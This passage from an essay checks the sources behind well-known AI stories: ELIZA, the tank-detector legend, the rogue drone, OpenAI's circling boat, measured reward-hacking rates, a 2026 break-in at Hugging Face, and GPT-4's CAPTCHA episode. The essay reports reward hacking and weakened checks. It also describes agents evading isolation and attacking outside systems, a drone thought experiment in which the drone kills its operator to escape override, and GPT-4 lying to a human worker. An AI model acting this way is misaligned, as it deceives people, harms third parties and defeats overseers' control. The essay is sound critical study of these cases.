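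They also heard from someone who had worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s and remembered the secretary introducing ELIZA to visitors at MIT, or at least to the informant. The informant believed she was also the "young lady". That would be some corroboration that she existed and used the program, but the informant also recalled Weizenbaum joking about it, so part of the memory may come from him. In August 2024 Berry and Ciston added that they now believed they knew her name "with a high degree of certainty" and were debating how to acknowledge her. Even with her name, we would need her own account to know why she wanted him out of the room.

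### Whether ELIZA fooled anyone

The claim that ELIZA passed for human has a different source. In *ELIZA*, the 1966 paper that introduced the program, Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that it was not human. This is his own report about his program, and it supports the claim that some people were fooled, but he did not say how many subjects there were or what he had told them beforehand. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) turns this into the stronger claim that "many people" believed they were talking with another human, and calls this the Eliza effect.

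Most writers use "Eliza effect" more loosely, for the tendency to credit a computer with more understanding than it has. The secretary could be an example of that, but not of mistaking a program for a person. *Beyond humanism*, a 2024 paper on relationships with chatbots, objects to treating such cases as deception, because users usually know they are talking to a machine and form a relationship with it anyway. The secretary's case fits this objection well, since Weizenbaum's only plain statement about her beliefs is that she knew she was talking to a machine.

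An experiment could have established how often people were fooled. In 1967 Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton, psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, published a study in which people typed conversations with ELIZA. Because speakers in an ordinary conversation adapt to each other, it is hard to tell who caused what, so the researchers wanted the program to hold one side steady while they studied the other. They used Weizenbaum's software with a slightly different script named YapYap. In one exchange that Berry and Ciston reproduce, a subject describes a depression that starts on going to work, and the program responds with a request for more detail.

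Researchers later found the original transcripts and the script among the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, and showed that the script reproduces the conversations exactly. Other people can therefore check what the program did, but they can't check the scene in Weizenbaum's office. The study supports the claims that ELIZA could keep up a plausible conversation and that at least one subject typed about personal distress. McGuire's team also reported that such conversations often led to disputes about whether the computer was intelligent, which they considered a distraction from their work. But according to Shrager, they were not explicitly studying how people interpreted the machine, and his history doesn't give the number of subjects or how many of them took ELIZA for a person. Without that count, the experiment can't support the claim that most early users were fooled.

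Garfinkel had already shown how little a conversation partner needs to contribute. In the late 1950s he invited people to ask a "counselor" yes-or-no questions about serious personal problems through a microphone. The participants did not know that the answers were random, and they found sense in them, often saying they could see at once what the counselor had in mind. Because Garfinkel controlled the answers, he could be sure that the meaning came from the listener, whereas Weizenbaum did not control what happened with his secretary.

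Shrager thinks that Weizenbaum built ELIZA for experiments of this sort, not as a chatbot. The full title of the 1966 paper calls it a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. In the paper, Weizenbaum proposes telling subjects that they are typing to a human, then making the program gradually worse to see when they stop believing it. He also signed an outline for a companion paper on understanding and misunderstanding, which he seems never to have finished. Shrager prefers these documents to the historian Pamela McCorduck's later account, based on interviews, in which ELIZA was meant to simulate or caricature a therapist. Documents from the time deserve more weight than later recollection, but these show only that Weizenbaum planned such research by 1966. He could have written the program for another reason and seen its use for research afterwards.

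Weizenbaum never ran the experiments. Other people's copies of ELIZA soon became better known than his original. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a nearby consulting company, wrote a version that spread among universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. A magazine printed another for home computers in 1977. Researchers rediscovered Weizenbaum's own code in 2021, after nobody had seen it for at least 50 years. *Inventing ELIZA* (Ciston, Berry and colleagues, 2026) publishes it with scripts that had been missing for decades. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) say the book argues that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform and "never merely the simple pattern-matching therapist" of popular memory. Anyone can now check in the code how ELIZA composed its replies, so this part of the story no longer depends on Weizenbaum's word.

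### The tank detector

In the popular story, the US Army wants a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers collect 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set, and it classifies the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. The photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather.

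Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, collected more than twenty versions for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They disagree about almost everything.

| Told in | Setting | The pictures | What the network detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | US Army, early days of neural networks | tanks on a sunny day, none on a cloudy day | shadows |
| 1998 | Pentagon, 1980s | tanks on a cloudy day, none on a sunny day | colour of the sky |
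| 2002 | Operation Desert Storm | friendly tanks under blue sky, enemy tanks in poor spy photographs | picture quality |
| 2011 | unnamed American research institution | two rolls of film, developed differently | total light |
| 2012 | army range | tanks in the morning, none after lunch | angle of the shadows |

Another man recalled hearing it in 1984 about pigeons. The versions contradict each other, so most must be wrong in their details, but a real failure could still be behind them, since people garble true stories too. The stronger evidence against the story is that nobody telling it names the researchers or cites a report of the failure. Branwen concludes that it "probably never happened", which seems about right.

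The earliest printed version that Branwen found is in a 1992 paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, and his brother Stuart. A similar version had appeared in a BBC documentary series the previous November. The brothers introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks) and gave no source. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert Dreyfus printed nearly the same passage in a 1992 book without the words "the legend of", so the book's readers had no warning that the brothers regarded the story as a legend.

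The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later said the story came from him. In a 2013 email to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier where a speaker described training a network to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks had obviously been made on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

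This is one man's memory of a clever remark he made fifty years before, and he named neither the speaker nor anyone else who heard it. In its favour, he claimed little, and did not say that anyone tested his suggestion or that the Army found it to be true. Even if he remembered perfectly, the email shows only that somebody once proposed the explanation, not that a tank detector failed. His remark is still the best candidate for the origin of the story.

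At least one real tank detector existed at about the right time. At Philco-Ford, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and they published a paper on their method in 1964. Branwen proposes that Fredkin heard a talk about this project and that listeners later turned his question into a finding. The dates and the subject fit, but there is no evidence that Fredkin attended a talk by Kanal or Randall. He also remembered a "random net", whereas Kanal's team had used statistical methods to calculate the detector's settings.

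If it was the same project, Fredkin's suggestion was probably wrong. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report on the team's early studies describes a processing step that removed differences in absolute brightness before the system sorted the images. Secrecy might explain why nobody published a rebuttal, though it could equally have hidden a failure.

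### Shortcuts with a record behind them

Many people who tell the tank story concede that it may be false but value its lesson, which holds without the story. A model may rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere, which researchers call shortcut learning. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, encountered this in a project on recognising insects. His student workers photographed 54 classes of insect in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that differed from day to day, so the patterns were a clue to the class. The resulting classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that influenced the answer, showed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. Dietterich is a much better witness than anyone who has told the tank story, because he was responsible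 for the project and found the result embarrassing.

Branwen quotes a more serious case from medicine, a one-line report from 2017 by Dan Piponi that a diagnostic network at work had used annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital. This helped because hospitals specialise in different injuries. John Zech and colleagues published a fuller demonstration in 2018, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About a third of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, against about 1 percent at another, so a model could score well by identifying where an image came from. Networks correctly identified the source of more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two hospitals.

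A network that can recognise the hospital may not be using it to diagnose pneumonia. Zech and colleagues tested this by varying how much the rate of pneumonia differed between two hospitals in the training data. When the difference was larger, the models scored better on new images from those hospitals but not on images from a third, as we would expect if they were using the hospital as a clue. The X-ray study is stronger evidence than the tank story would be even if the story were true, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

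Real shortcuts are usually less complete than the one in the tank story. Branwen cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of images saw its score fall from 57 percent to 36 percent on another. The loss was large, but the program had still learned something about cars. Branwen argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger, and that a modern network would be unlikely to rely on brightness alone, partly because researchers now often train on artificially lightened and darkened copies of each picture. This is a good argument about brightness, but such training offers less protection against a shortcut such as a hospital's markings, which remain visible when the picture gets lighter.

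Some people replace the tanks with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, but this example is also unsuitable, because its creators made it fail on purpose. For *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin chose 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They wanted to know whether people would notice the problem, and whether LIME, their method for showing which parts of an image influenced a classifier, would help. A 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk presents the classifier as a network that "learned incorrectly".

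At first 10 of their 27 subjects trusted the bad classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment is good evidence that an explanation can expose a shortcut, but it can't show that networks learn shortcuts by accident, because the researchers introduced this one deliberately.

Current models still take shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) tested six leading AI models on six medical benchmarks that combine text with images. The models often chose the right answer even without the image. They may have picked up clues in the wording or remembered the questions from training. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret medical images.

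### The rogue drone

The origin of the tank story was lost over decades, but the only source for the rogue drone story withdrew it within days of its becoming famous. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator having the final say on each strike. The operator sometimes refused permission, which cost the drone points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers began deducting points for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send it orders.

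News outlets around the world picked up the summary at the start of June. An Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, told *Insider* that the service had conducted no such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said he had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force had never run it, he said, and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

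Everyone who reported a test was relying on Hamilton. They had reason to believe him, since the summary quoted him as saying "We were training it in simulation", which sounds like a participant's account. Once he withdrew it, no evidence remained that any test had taken place. The Air Force denied the story too, but it had an obvious interest in doing so, so its statement alone would not be decisive. Someone who suspects a cover-up would need a log of the test or a participant's testimony.

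The reasoning in the thought experiment is sound, though limited. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten targets worth one point each and the operator forbids four of the strikes. An obedient drone scores 6. A drone that kills the operator and then destroys all ten targets scores 10. If the designers deduct 5 points for killing the operator, that plan scores 5, less than obedience, but destroying the tower and then all ten targets still scores 10, because the penalty covers only one way of escaping control.

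These sums show which plan would score highest, but not whether a drone would find that plan in training. The drone could find it only in a simulation that let it attack the operator and the tower, and fire without permission once they were gone. A real test would have shown whether an agent discovers such a plan by trial and error, how long that takes and how often it happens. Hamilton's story seemed to provide that evidence, which is why it made headlines when the argument alone would not have.

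The society added Hamilton's correction to its summary but left the original passage in place. Anyone who copies the passage alone is repeating an account of a test that Hamilton, its only source, has withdrawn.

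## A demonstration reported in a blog post: the boat that circled for points

The boat is much better evidence that reward hacking happens than Colonel Hamilton's drone, which existed only in a thought experiment. OpenAI did train an agent to steer the boat, and anyone can watch the video. But the written account is one short blog post, and people now use the story to support general claims about AI that a single game can't establish.

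### What OpenAI reported

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote the post for OpenAI in December 2016, soon after it had begun using Universe, its software for training and measuring agents. The games it trained agents on included CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI expected the score to reflect how well an agent raced, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of learning systems on racing games.

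The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

That figure isn't a reliable measure of skill, because the agent and the human players may have had different goals. The agent was maximising its score, while Clark and Amodei expected that the vast majority of humans would try to complete the course. Someone who knew about the lagoon might have matched the agent. Clark and Amodei also wrote that circling earned more than anyone could earn by completing the course in the normal way. This claim is stronger because it covers the best possible race, not just the people who happened to play, but they don't explain how they established it.

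They also leave out how many agents OpenAI trained on the game, how many of those ended up in the lagoon, which learning method OpenAI used and how long the training took. The average could come from many games played by a single trained agent. They include no code and don't describe who the human players were, how many took part or what OpenAI asked them to do.

For a longer discussion, the post refers readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). That paper came out six months before the post and sets out research problems, so it is not a fuller report of the experiment. Later accounts don't give a fuller report either. DeepMind credits its clip of the boat to the post, and Broadview Press's *Case Study* (2025), a textbook exercise, recommends only the post for further reading. Neither account mentions anyone repeating the experiment.

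The video is therefore the main public record. It shows a boat circling and hitting targets, which is enough to support the claim that this behavior occurred, especially since OpenAI was reporting its own mistaken assumption. Viewers can't tell from the video how OpenAI trained the agent or whether the clip is typical.

### Why circling can beat finishing

An agent that maximises its total score can do better by never finishing the race, as a toy example with invented figures shows. Suppose a game stops after 180 seconds or when the boat finishes, whichever comes first, and each target is worth 10 points. A boat that races hits 40 targets and finishes after 120 seconds, scoring 400. A boat that heads for the lagoon spends 20 seconds getting there without scoring, then circles, hitting three targets on each 10-second lap. It has time for 16 laps, so it scores 16 × 3 × 10 = 480, or 20 percent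 more.

The racing boat scores slightly faster than the circling boat until it finishes, at 3.3 points a second against 3. It ends up with fewer points because it can't score after crossing the finish line, and the gap widens the longer the game runs.

| Time limit | Laps of the lagoon | Score for circling | Score for racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 seconds | 13 | 390 | 400 |
| 180 seconds | 16 | 480 | 400 |
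| 600 seconds | 58 | 1,740 | 400 |

The obvious remedy is a bonus for finishing. Any bonus above 80 points makes racing the better choice in the 180-second game, but the bonus would have to exceed 1,340 points in the 600-second game. A designer who tested a 100-point bonus in short games would think the problem was solved, but it would return in long ones.

Training makes actions more likely when high scores follow them, so an agent that enters the lagoon by chance and scores well there will tend to go back. It doesn't need to reason its way to this strategy or know that it is in a race. Unlike the drone story, OpenAI's experiment shows that an agent can learn such behaviour by trial and error.

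### What retellings change

Some retellings give the agent an instruction it never had. The web essay *Prescient Non-Fiction* describes an AI "tasked with winning a boat racing game", but in OpenAI's account the agent learned only from the score, which the researchers hoped would stand for winning. The essay then says the machine is "doing exactly what we told it to do", which is closer to the post but contradicts the earlier description, since an agent told to win would not be obeying by circling. Broadview Press correctly separates the intended objective from the points, but it calls CoastRunners an Atari game, whereas the post has a screenshot of a web game.

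In the post, the points come from the targets, and the agent scores highly "despite repeatedly catching on fire". The fires are the most memorable part of the story, so a listener could easily think the boat earned points for them. Clark and Amodei don't mention whether the boat was penalized for fires or crashes. If it was, the penalty was too small to drive the agent out of the lagoon.

Net Literacy's *from openai faulty reward functions in the wild* (2020), an entry in a list of AI resources, says the agent beat humans by 20 percent "when it cheated". But OpenAI's post mentions no rule against circling that the boat could have broken, and no order to race that it could have disobeyed. Some of the drama does come from OpenAI. Near the start of the post, Clark and Amodei wrote that a badly specified reward encourages an agent to "subvert its environment", which makes the boat sound like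 a saboteur.

DeepMind's version changes who made the mistake by describing the points as a "shaping reward", which suggests that researchers had added them to guide the agent towards the finish. In the post, the points are the game's own score, which works well enough for human players who want to race anyway. OpenAI's mistake was to assume that it would work equally well for an agent with no other reason to race. Other errors are merely odd. A preview copy of the AI Incident Database's entry on the case describes CoastRunners as "a plane racing game" in which the AI flew round an island.

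### A faulty measure or a general tendency

On one reading, the boat shows only that OpenAI chose a bad measure. OpenAI wanted the agent to race but rewarded it for hitting targets. The learning itself worked, since the agent became very good at hitting them. The remedies that Clark and Amodei suggested fit this reading, because each gives the agent better information about what people want. The agent could imitate human players, receive ratings from human judges, or train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Clark and Amodei thought that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have stopped the circling, but they reported no test of this.

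On the other reading, the boat is an example of a general tendency. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, and training favours any behaviour that raises the proxy, whether or not it serves the purpose. Clark and Amodei also drew this lesson, writing that using proxies often works well but sometimes leads to undesired or even dangerous actions. One example can't show how often either happens. OpenAI may have been able to make a rough count, since CoastRunners was part of a benchmark of racing games. The post would have been much more informative if Clark and Amodei had reported how many games the benchmark contained and in how many of them an agent scored well without racing.

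The general claim came before the boat. Amodei and colleagues had already listed "avoiding reward hacking" among five practical research problems. Amodei co-wrote both the paper and the post, so the boat gave him a vivid illustration of something he already believed. *Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves* (Metz, 2017), a *New York Times* article, soon brought the boat to a wider public. It explained that researchers specify a reward "the machine should strive for". That wording favours the second reading because it suggests an agent with an ambition. The boat's entry in the AI Incident Database has labels that fit both readings. One is "Specification", and another, which a machine assigned, is AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

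The two readings are compatible, and they differ mainly on how much a better measure would help. If the problem is one careless choice, human feedback should fix it, but human feedback is also a proxy. In another well-known case, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball fooled the human observer by hovering in front of it. Scoring the boat by a person's judgement instead of the game's points would probably have kept it on the course, but it would not have removed every difference between what was measured and what was wanted.

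### Measured rates in 2025 and 2026

The claw example comes from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The survey also tells the boat story, but calls the targets "powerups" and cites DeepMind's retelling instead of OpenAI's post. By 2026, the general claim no longer depended on the boat story, because several groups had counted cases of reward hacking in language models. These groups include METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities; Cursor, which makes a coding tool; and the research group Transluce.

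| Source of the count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February to March 2026 | attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark | tried to reward hack in about 80% |
| Cursor, June 2026 | successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the SWE-bench Pro coding test | 63% retrieved a known solution |
| Transluce, August 2026 | users' real coding sessions | nearly 2% severe |

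Averaging these figures would make no sense. Cursor's figure is a share of successful runs only, and an AI auditor decided which solutions the model had looked up. Transluce looked at ordinary work, where cheating meant overstating success or weakening the checks on the model. Together they show that reward hacking is common on some tests and that something similar happens outside tests, but there is no single rate at which AI cheats. Anthropic's finding about Claude Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence of frequency. On BrowseComp, a test that requires searching the web, the model recovered the answer key twice and tried and failed another 16 times. Rogero gives no total number of runs, so these 18 cases show only that such attempts occur.

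Language models also provide evidence that the boat could not, because they can read instructions. In a 2025 test that Rogero reproduces, METR gave a model the same task with different wording. The model reward hacked in 80 percent of attempts with the original prompt, and just as often when METR added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95 percent when METR asked it to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. That increase may be chance. All the reported rates are multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 attempts per prompt, which would make the difference 19 hacks against 16. But the instructions came nowhere near stopping the behaviour, and a model that ignores a request not to cheat can fairly be said to disobey.

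Other recent cases look more like the boat. Several versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced it to an automated judge that was supposed to reward a "Nerdy" personality but happened to give higher scores to outputs about such creatures. The models' outputs were then used to train later models. Nobody had told the models not to mention goblins, so the fault lay entirely in the judge's scoring.

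It is much less clear whether more capable models reward hack more often. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tests that a model can pass only by exploiting them, more capable models also generally hacked more often, except for Claude models. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models hacked less. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

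One explanation is that capability has two opposite effects on reward hacking. A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly, so it needs exploits less often, but it is better at finding them when it gets stuck. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak model gets stuck on 60 of 100 tasks and finds an exploit for a quarter of those. A strong model gets stuck on 20 and finds an exploit for three quarters. Each hacks 15 tasks. If the tasks become harder, so that the strong model also gets stuck on 60, it hacks 45. Another benchmark in the survey, by the researcher Kunvar Thaman, fits this explanation, since models that did not reward hack on standard tasks sometimes resumed on harder versions.

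Rogero is more confident that reward hacking has become more sophisticated. The evidence is a series of notable cases, the last of which is the break-in at Hugging Face. Such cases would be a poor way to estimate how often reward hacking happens, but they are better evidence of its growing sophistication, because older models could not have carried out the most elaborate exploits.

### The Hugging Face break-in

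In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is already becoming a founding example. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reprints the example of the circling boat as an early case of the same behaviour.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

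In the first official explanation, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken in "to obtain test solutions" and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". But five weeks later, outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

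Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out a way to produce the flags. But the academic paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. Many of them could not have used it, since the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks have no solution of the intended kind. So agents with a correct flag looked for a way to make it seem legitimate.

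The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mistaken about the scorer, because OpenAI's version checked only the flag. They could have received full marks by submitting what they already had, and OpenAI wrote that they did everything else "for no improvement on evaluation score". This makes the break-in an awkward example of reward hacking, because the agents tried to get a pass by forbidden means but did not raise their score, whereas the boat did score highly without racing.

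Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its classification, 97 agents expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When each agent was assigned a single main motive, it was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary for Redwood Research, also ranks the scorer first, but Greenblatt was one of the three investigators, so it does not independently corroborate the result.

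The first two figures matter more than the ranking. If 97 agents had one interest and 89 had the other, at least 86 of the 100 had both. An agent with a flag might still want a worked solution to make its own success look honest. This helps explain how OpenAI could write, in the same August account, that looking up solutions was "a primary driver" and that most agents already had the correct flag.

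The 60 percent may also be only approximate, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the classifying, also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour may also have differed from those that led it. The agent that first suggested looking on Hugging Face wanted records of another model's attempts at a similar test, and a later leader of the attack hoped to find other agents' logs for its own task. Both motives are closer to the July explanation.

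The July account is therefore more incomplete than false. Many agents did seek solutions, but slightly more were interested in the scorer, and that interest was probably the most common main motive. OpenAI has added a link to its August findings at the top of the July page and left the original explanation in place.

This record is much more detailed than the one for the boat. The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. But the public can't check most of it, because OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report and limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. Retellings have already begun to differ from the report. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported within a week that "thousands" of agents had collaborated on the board, but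 the investigators had counted roughly 1,200.

Of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. They did not decide independently, because they were reading one another's messages and some took instructions from others. Even the correct number therefore overstates the evidence about how often AI agents attack outside companies, since the incident is closer to one case than to several hundred.

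The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it applies to its public products. In a later test, it found that agents using ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Most of the trouble came from tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the 898 tasks, and they made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

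The words that don't fit the boat accurately describe many of these agents. Their instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. A few refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

The purpose of the attack affects what would prevent a repeat. If it had been only to get the answers, keeping solutions out of the agents' reach would have removed the reason for the attack. That would have done little to stop an agent that already had its flag and was trying to fool a scorer. OpenAI says it is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely. This would help in either case, provided that the scores used in that training distinguish impossible tasks from those the model merely stopped trying to solve.

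## Arranged tests reported as spontaneous acts: Facebook's bots, the CAPTCHA worker and the blackmail test

OpenAI designed the test behind the Hugging Face break-in but did not plan the break-in. In three older stories, researchers arranged much more of what happened, and retellings leave their part out. Two Facebook chatbots supposedly invented a secret language and were shut down by alarmed engineers. OpenAI's GPT-4 supposedly ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out, and hired a person to solve it. Anthropic's model Claude supposedly blackmailed an engineer who was about to replace it. Each story comes from a real experiment, and the people who ran it published an account of what they did.

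### Facebook's negotiating bots

In *Deal or No Deal* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to bargain with people in English. Two bargainers see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and must divide them. Each has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. If they report different deals, both score zero. In one game, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the program and the other items nothing, while every item was worth something to the person. The program got the hats, for 10 points, and the person got the rest, for 6.

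The researchers first trained a program to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the program bargained with a second program and received its score in each deal as a reward.

That score depended only on who got which items, so bad English didn't lower it as long as both programs recorded the same deal. If one program happens to repeat a word and the other responds by accepting a split that favours the first, training reinforces the repetition. If the second program is also learning, it can adapt to the repetition, and nothing pushes either program back towards English. Lewis and colleagues give the result one sentence, reporting that updating both programs "led to divergence from human language".

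They made two changes. They froze the second program so it kept responding like the people it had learned from. A learner that drifted too far from English would have had trouble making deals with it. They also gave the learner a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. A little drift remained, since the trained program was slightly worse than the purely imitative one at predicting what people wrote, though the researchers point out that the cause may be tougher bargaining rather than worse English.

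The *Telegraph* ran the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", quoted in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), an article in *Fortune*. According to Kahn, however, the researchers changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with humans, and the work continued. The paper supports this account. It treats the drift as a training problem with a known remedy and reports how the improved programs bargained with paid human workers. The toughest program outscored the workers 4.6 points to 4.2 on average, although 43 percent of its negotiations ended without a deal.

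Even "language" may be too strong a word. Kahn describes the shorthand as efficient and translates "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Lewis and colleagues print none of the garbled dialogue and report no test of whether it had stable meanings. One such test would be to check whether the number of repeated words predicts the number of items a program wants. Without a test like that, the text could be a code or just meaningless repetition that didn't lower the program's score.

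The paper itself does make one dramatic claim, that the programs had "learnt to deceive". Its evidence is that they sometimes asked for an item that was worthless to them and later gave it up as a concession. In the game with the hats, the program opened by asking for everything except the ball, including four books it had no use for. That could be a feint or an ordinary high opening bid. The researchers found "numerous cases" but did not count them or compare them with how often the programs asked for worthless items and gained no advantage.

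Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the paper, told Kahn in February 2026 that he was seeing "that same movie play out over and over again". He was talking about Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post. Some of the agents appeared to discuss setting up encrypted channels that humans could not read, and news outlets ran headlines announcing a robot conspiracy. Batra thought people were again seeing intention in behaviour that had a reasonable mechanical explanation.

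The explanation is probably different this time. Facebook's bots drifted because training rewarded them for making deals, whereas the agents on Moltbook had already been trained and were not learning from their posts. Kahn argues that they asked for privacy because people on Reddit and robots in science fiction often do, and the models had learned from text full of both. Batra added that their training data no doubt included news coverage of his own experiment. Some of the evidence was also fake. A researcher who investigated the most viral screenshots linked two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and found that a third showed a post that did not exist.

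Batra isn't a neutral judge, since the press had distorted his own work and he now runs a company building an AI agent. But he did call the software behind Moltbook's agents a "security nightmare", because the agents could act on their users' computers. His comparison also doesn't rule out agents coordinating for a purpose of their own, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did five months later on a message board they had improvised.

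### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tells the CAPTCHA story in five bullet points. GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asks, apparently joking, whether he is dealing with a robot. The model, "when prompted to reason out loud", writes that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse. It then tells the worker that it has a vision impairment, and he supplies the answer.

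The testers were ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, later renamed METR. They wanted to know whether early versions of GPT-4 could acquire resources, copy themselves to other computers and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's report says, just before and just after the bullet points, that the model was "ineffective" at this. The excerpt attracted more attention than expected, so the team published a transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows who did what.

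| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Decided to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a puzzle-solving service | the evaluators, in the prompt |
| Supplied a TaskRabbit account, the false name "Mary Brown" and a debit card with $250 | the evaluators |
| Wrote the job advertisement, offered $20 and picked a worker | GPT-4 |
| Clicked, typed and described each web page in text | a researcher, on GPT-4's commands |
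| Thought of asking the same worker to solve the CAPTCHA at login | the researcher |
| Wrote the false reply | GPT-4 |

In the fifth step, the researcher corrected GPT-4 outright. GPT-4 had proposed delegating the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher deleted this and wrote instead that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The plan still failed, because the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time GPT-4 had received the worker's last answer, given him five stars and added a 10 percent tip. The researcher did not want to bother him again and ended the test.

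In a 2024 *New Yorker* article, quoted in Boing Boing's *AI is either going to save us or kill us or both* (2024), a CAPTCHA blocks the AI from a website, "So it used a work-around" and hired someone. This version credits the model with the evaluators' idea. Futurism called the episode a "terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control", although a human carried out every click. The blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* sensibly asks how an AI that can't handle a CAPTCHA manages an online payment. The AI had a person to press the buttons and a card that someone else had paid for.

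Other retellings exaggerate how much the testers arranged. Kent (2023), in *Art's Intelligence*, wrote that the testers had instructed GPT-4 never to reveal what it was and to come up with an excuse. In the transcript, both ideas come from the model's own reasoning. OpenAI's phrase "prompted to reason out loud" may have caused the confusion, because a hurried reader could think someone had prompted the excuse.

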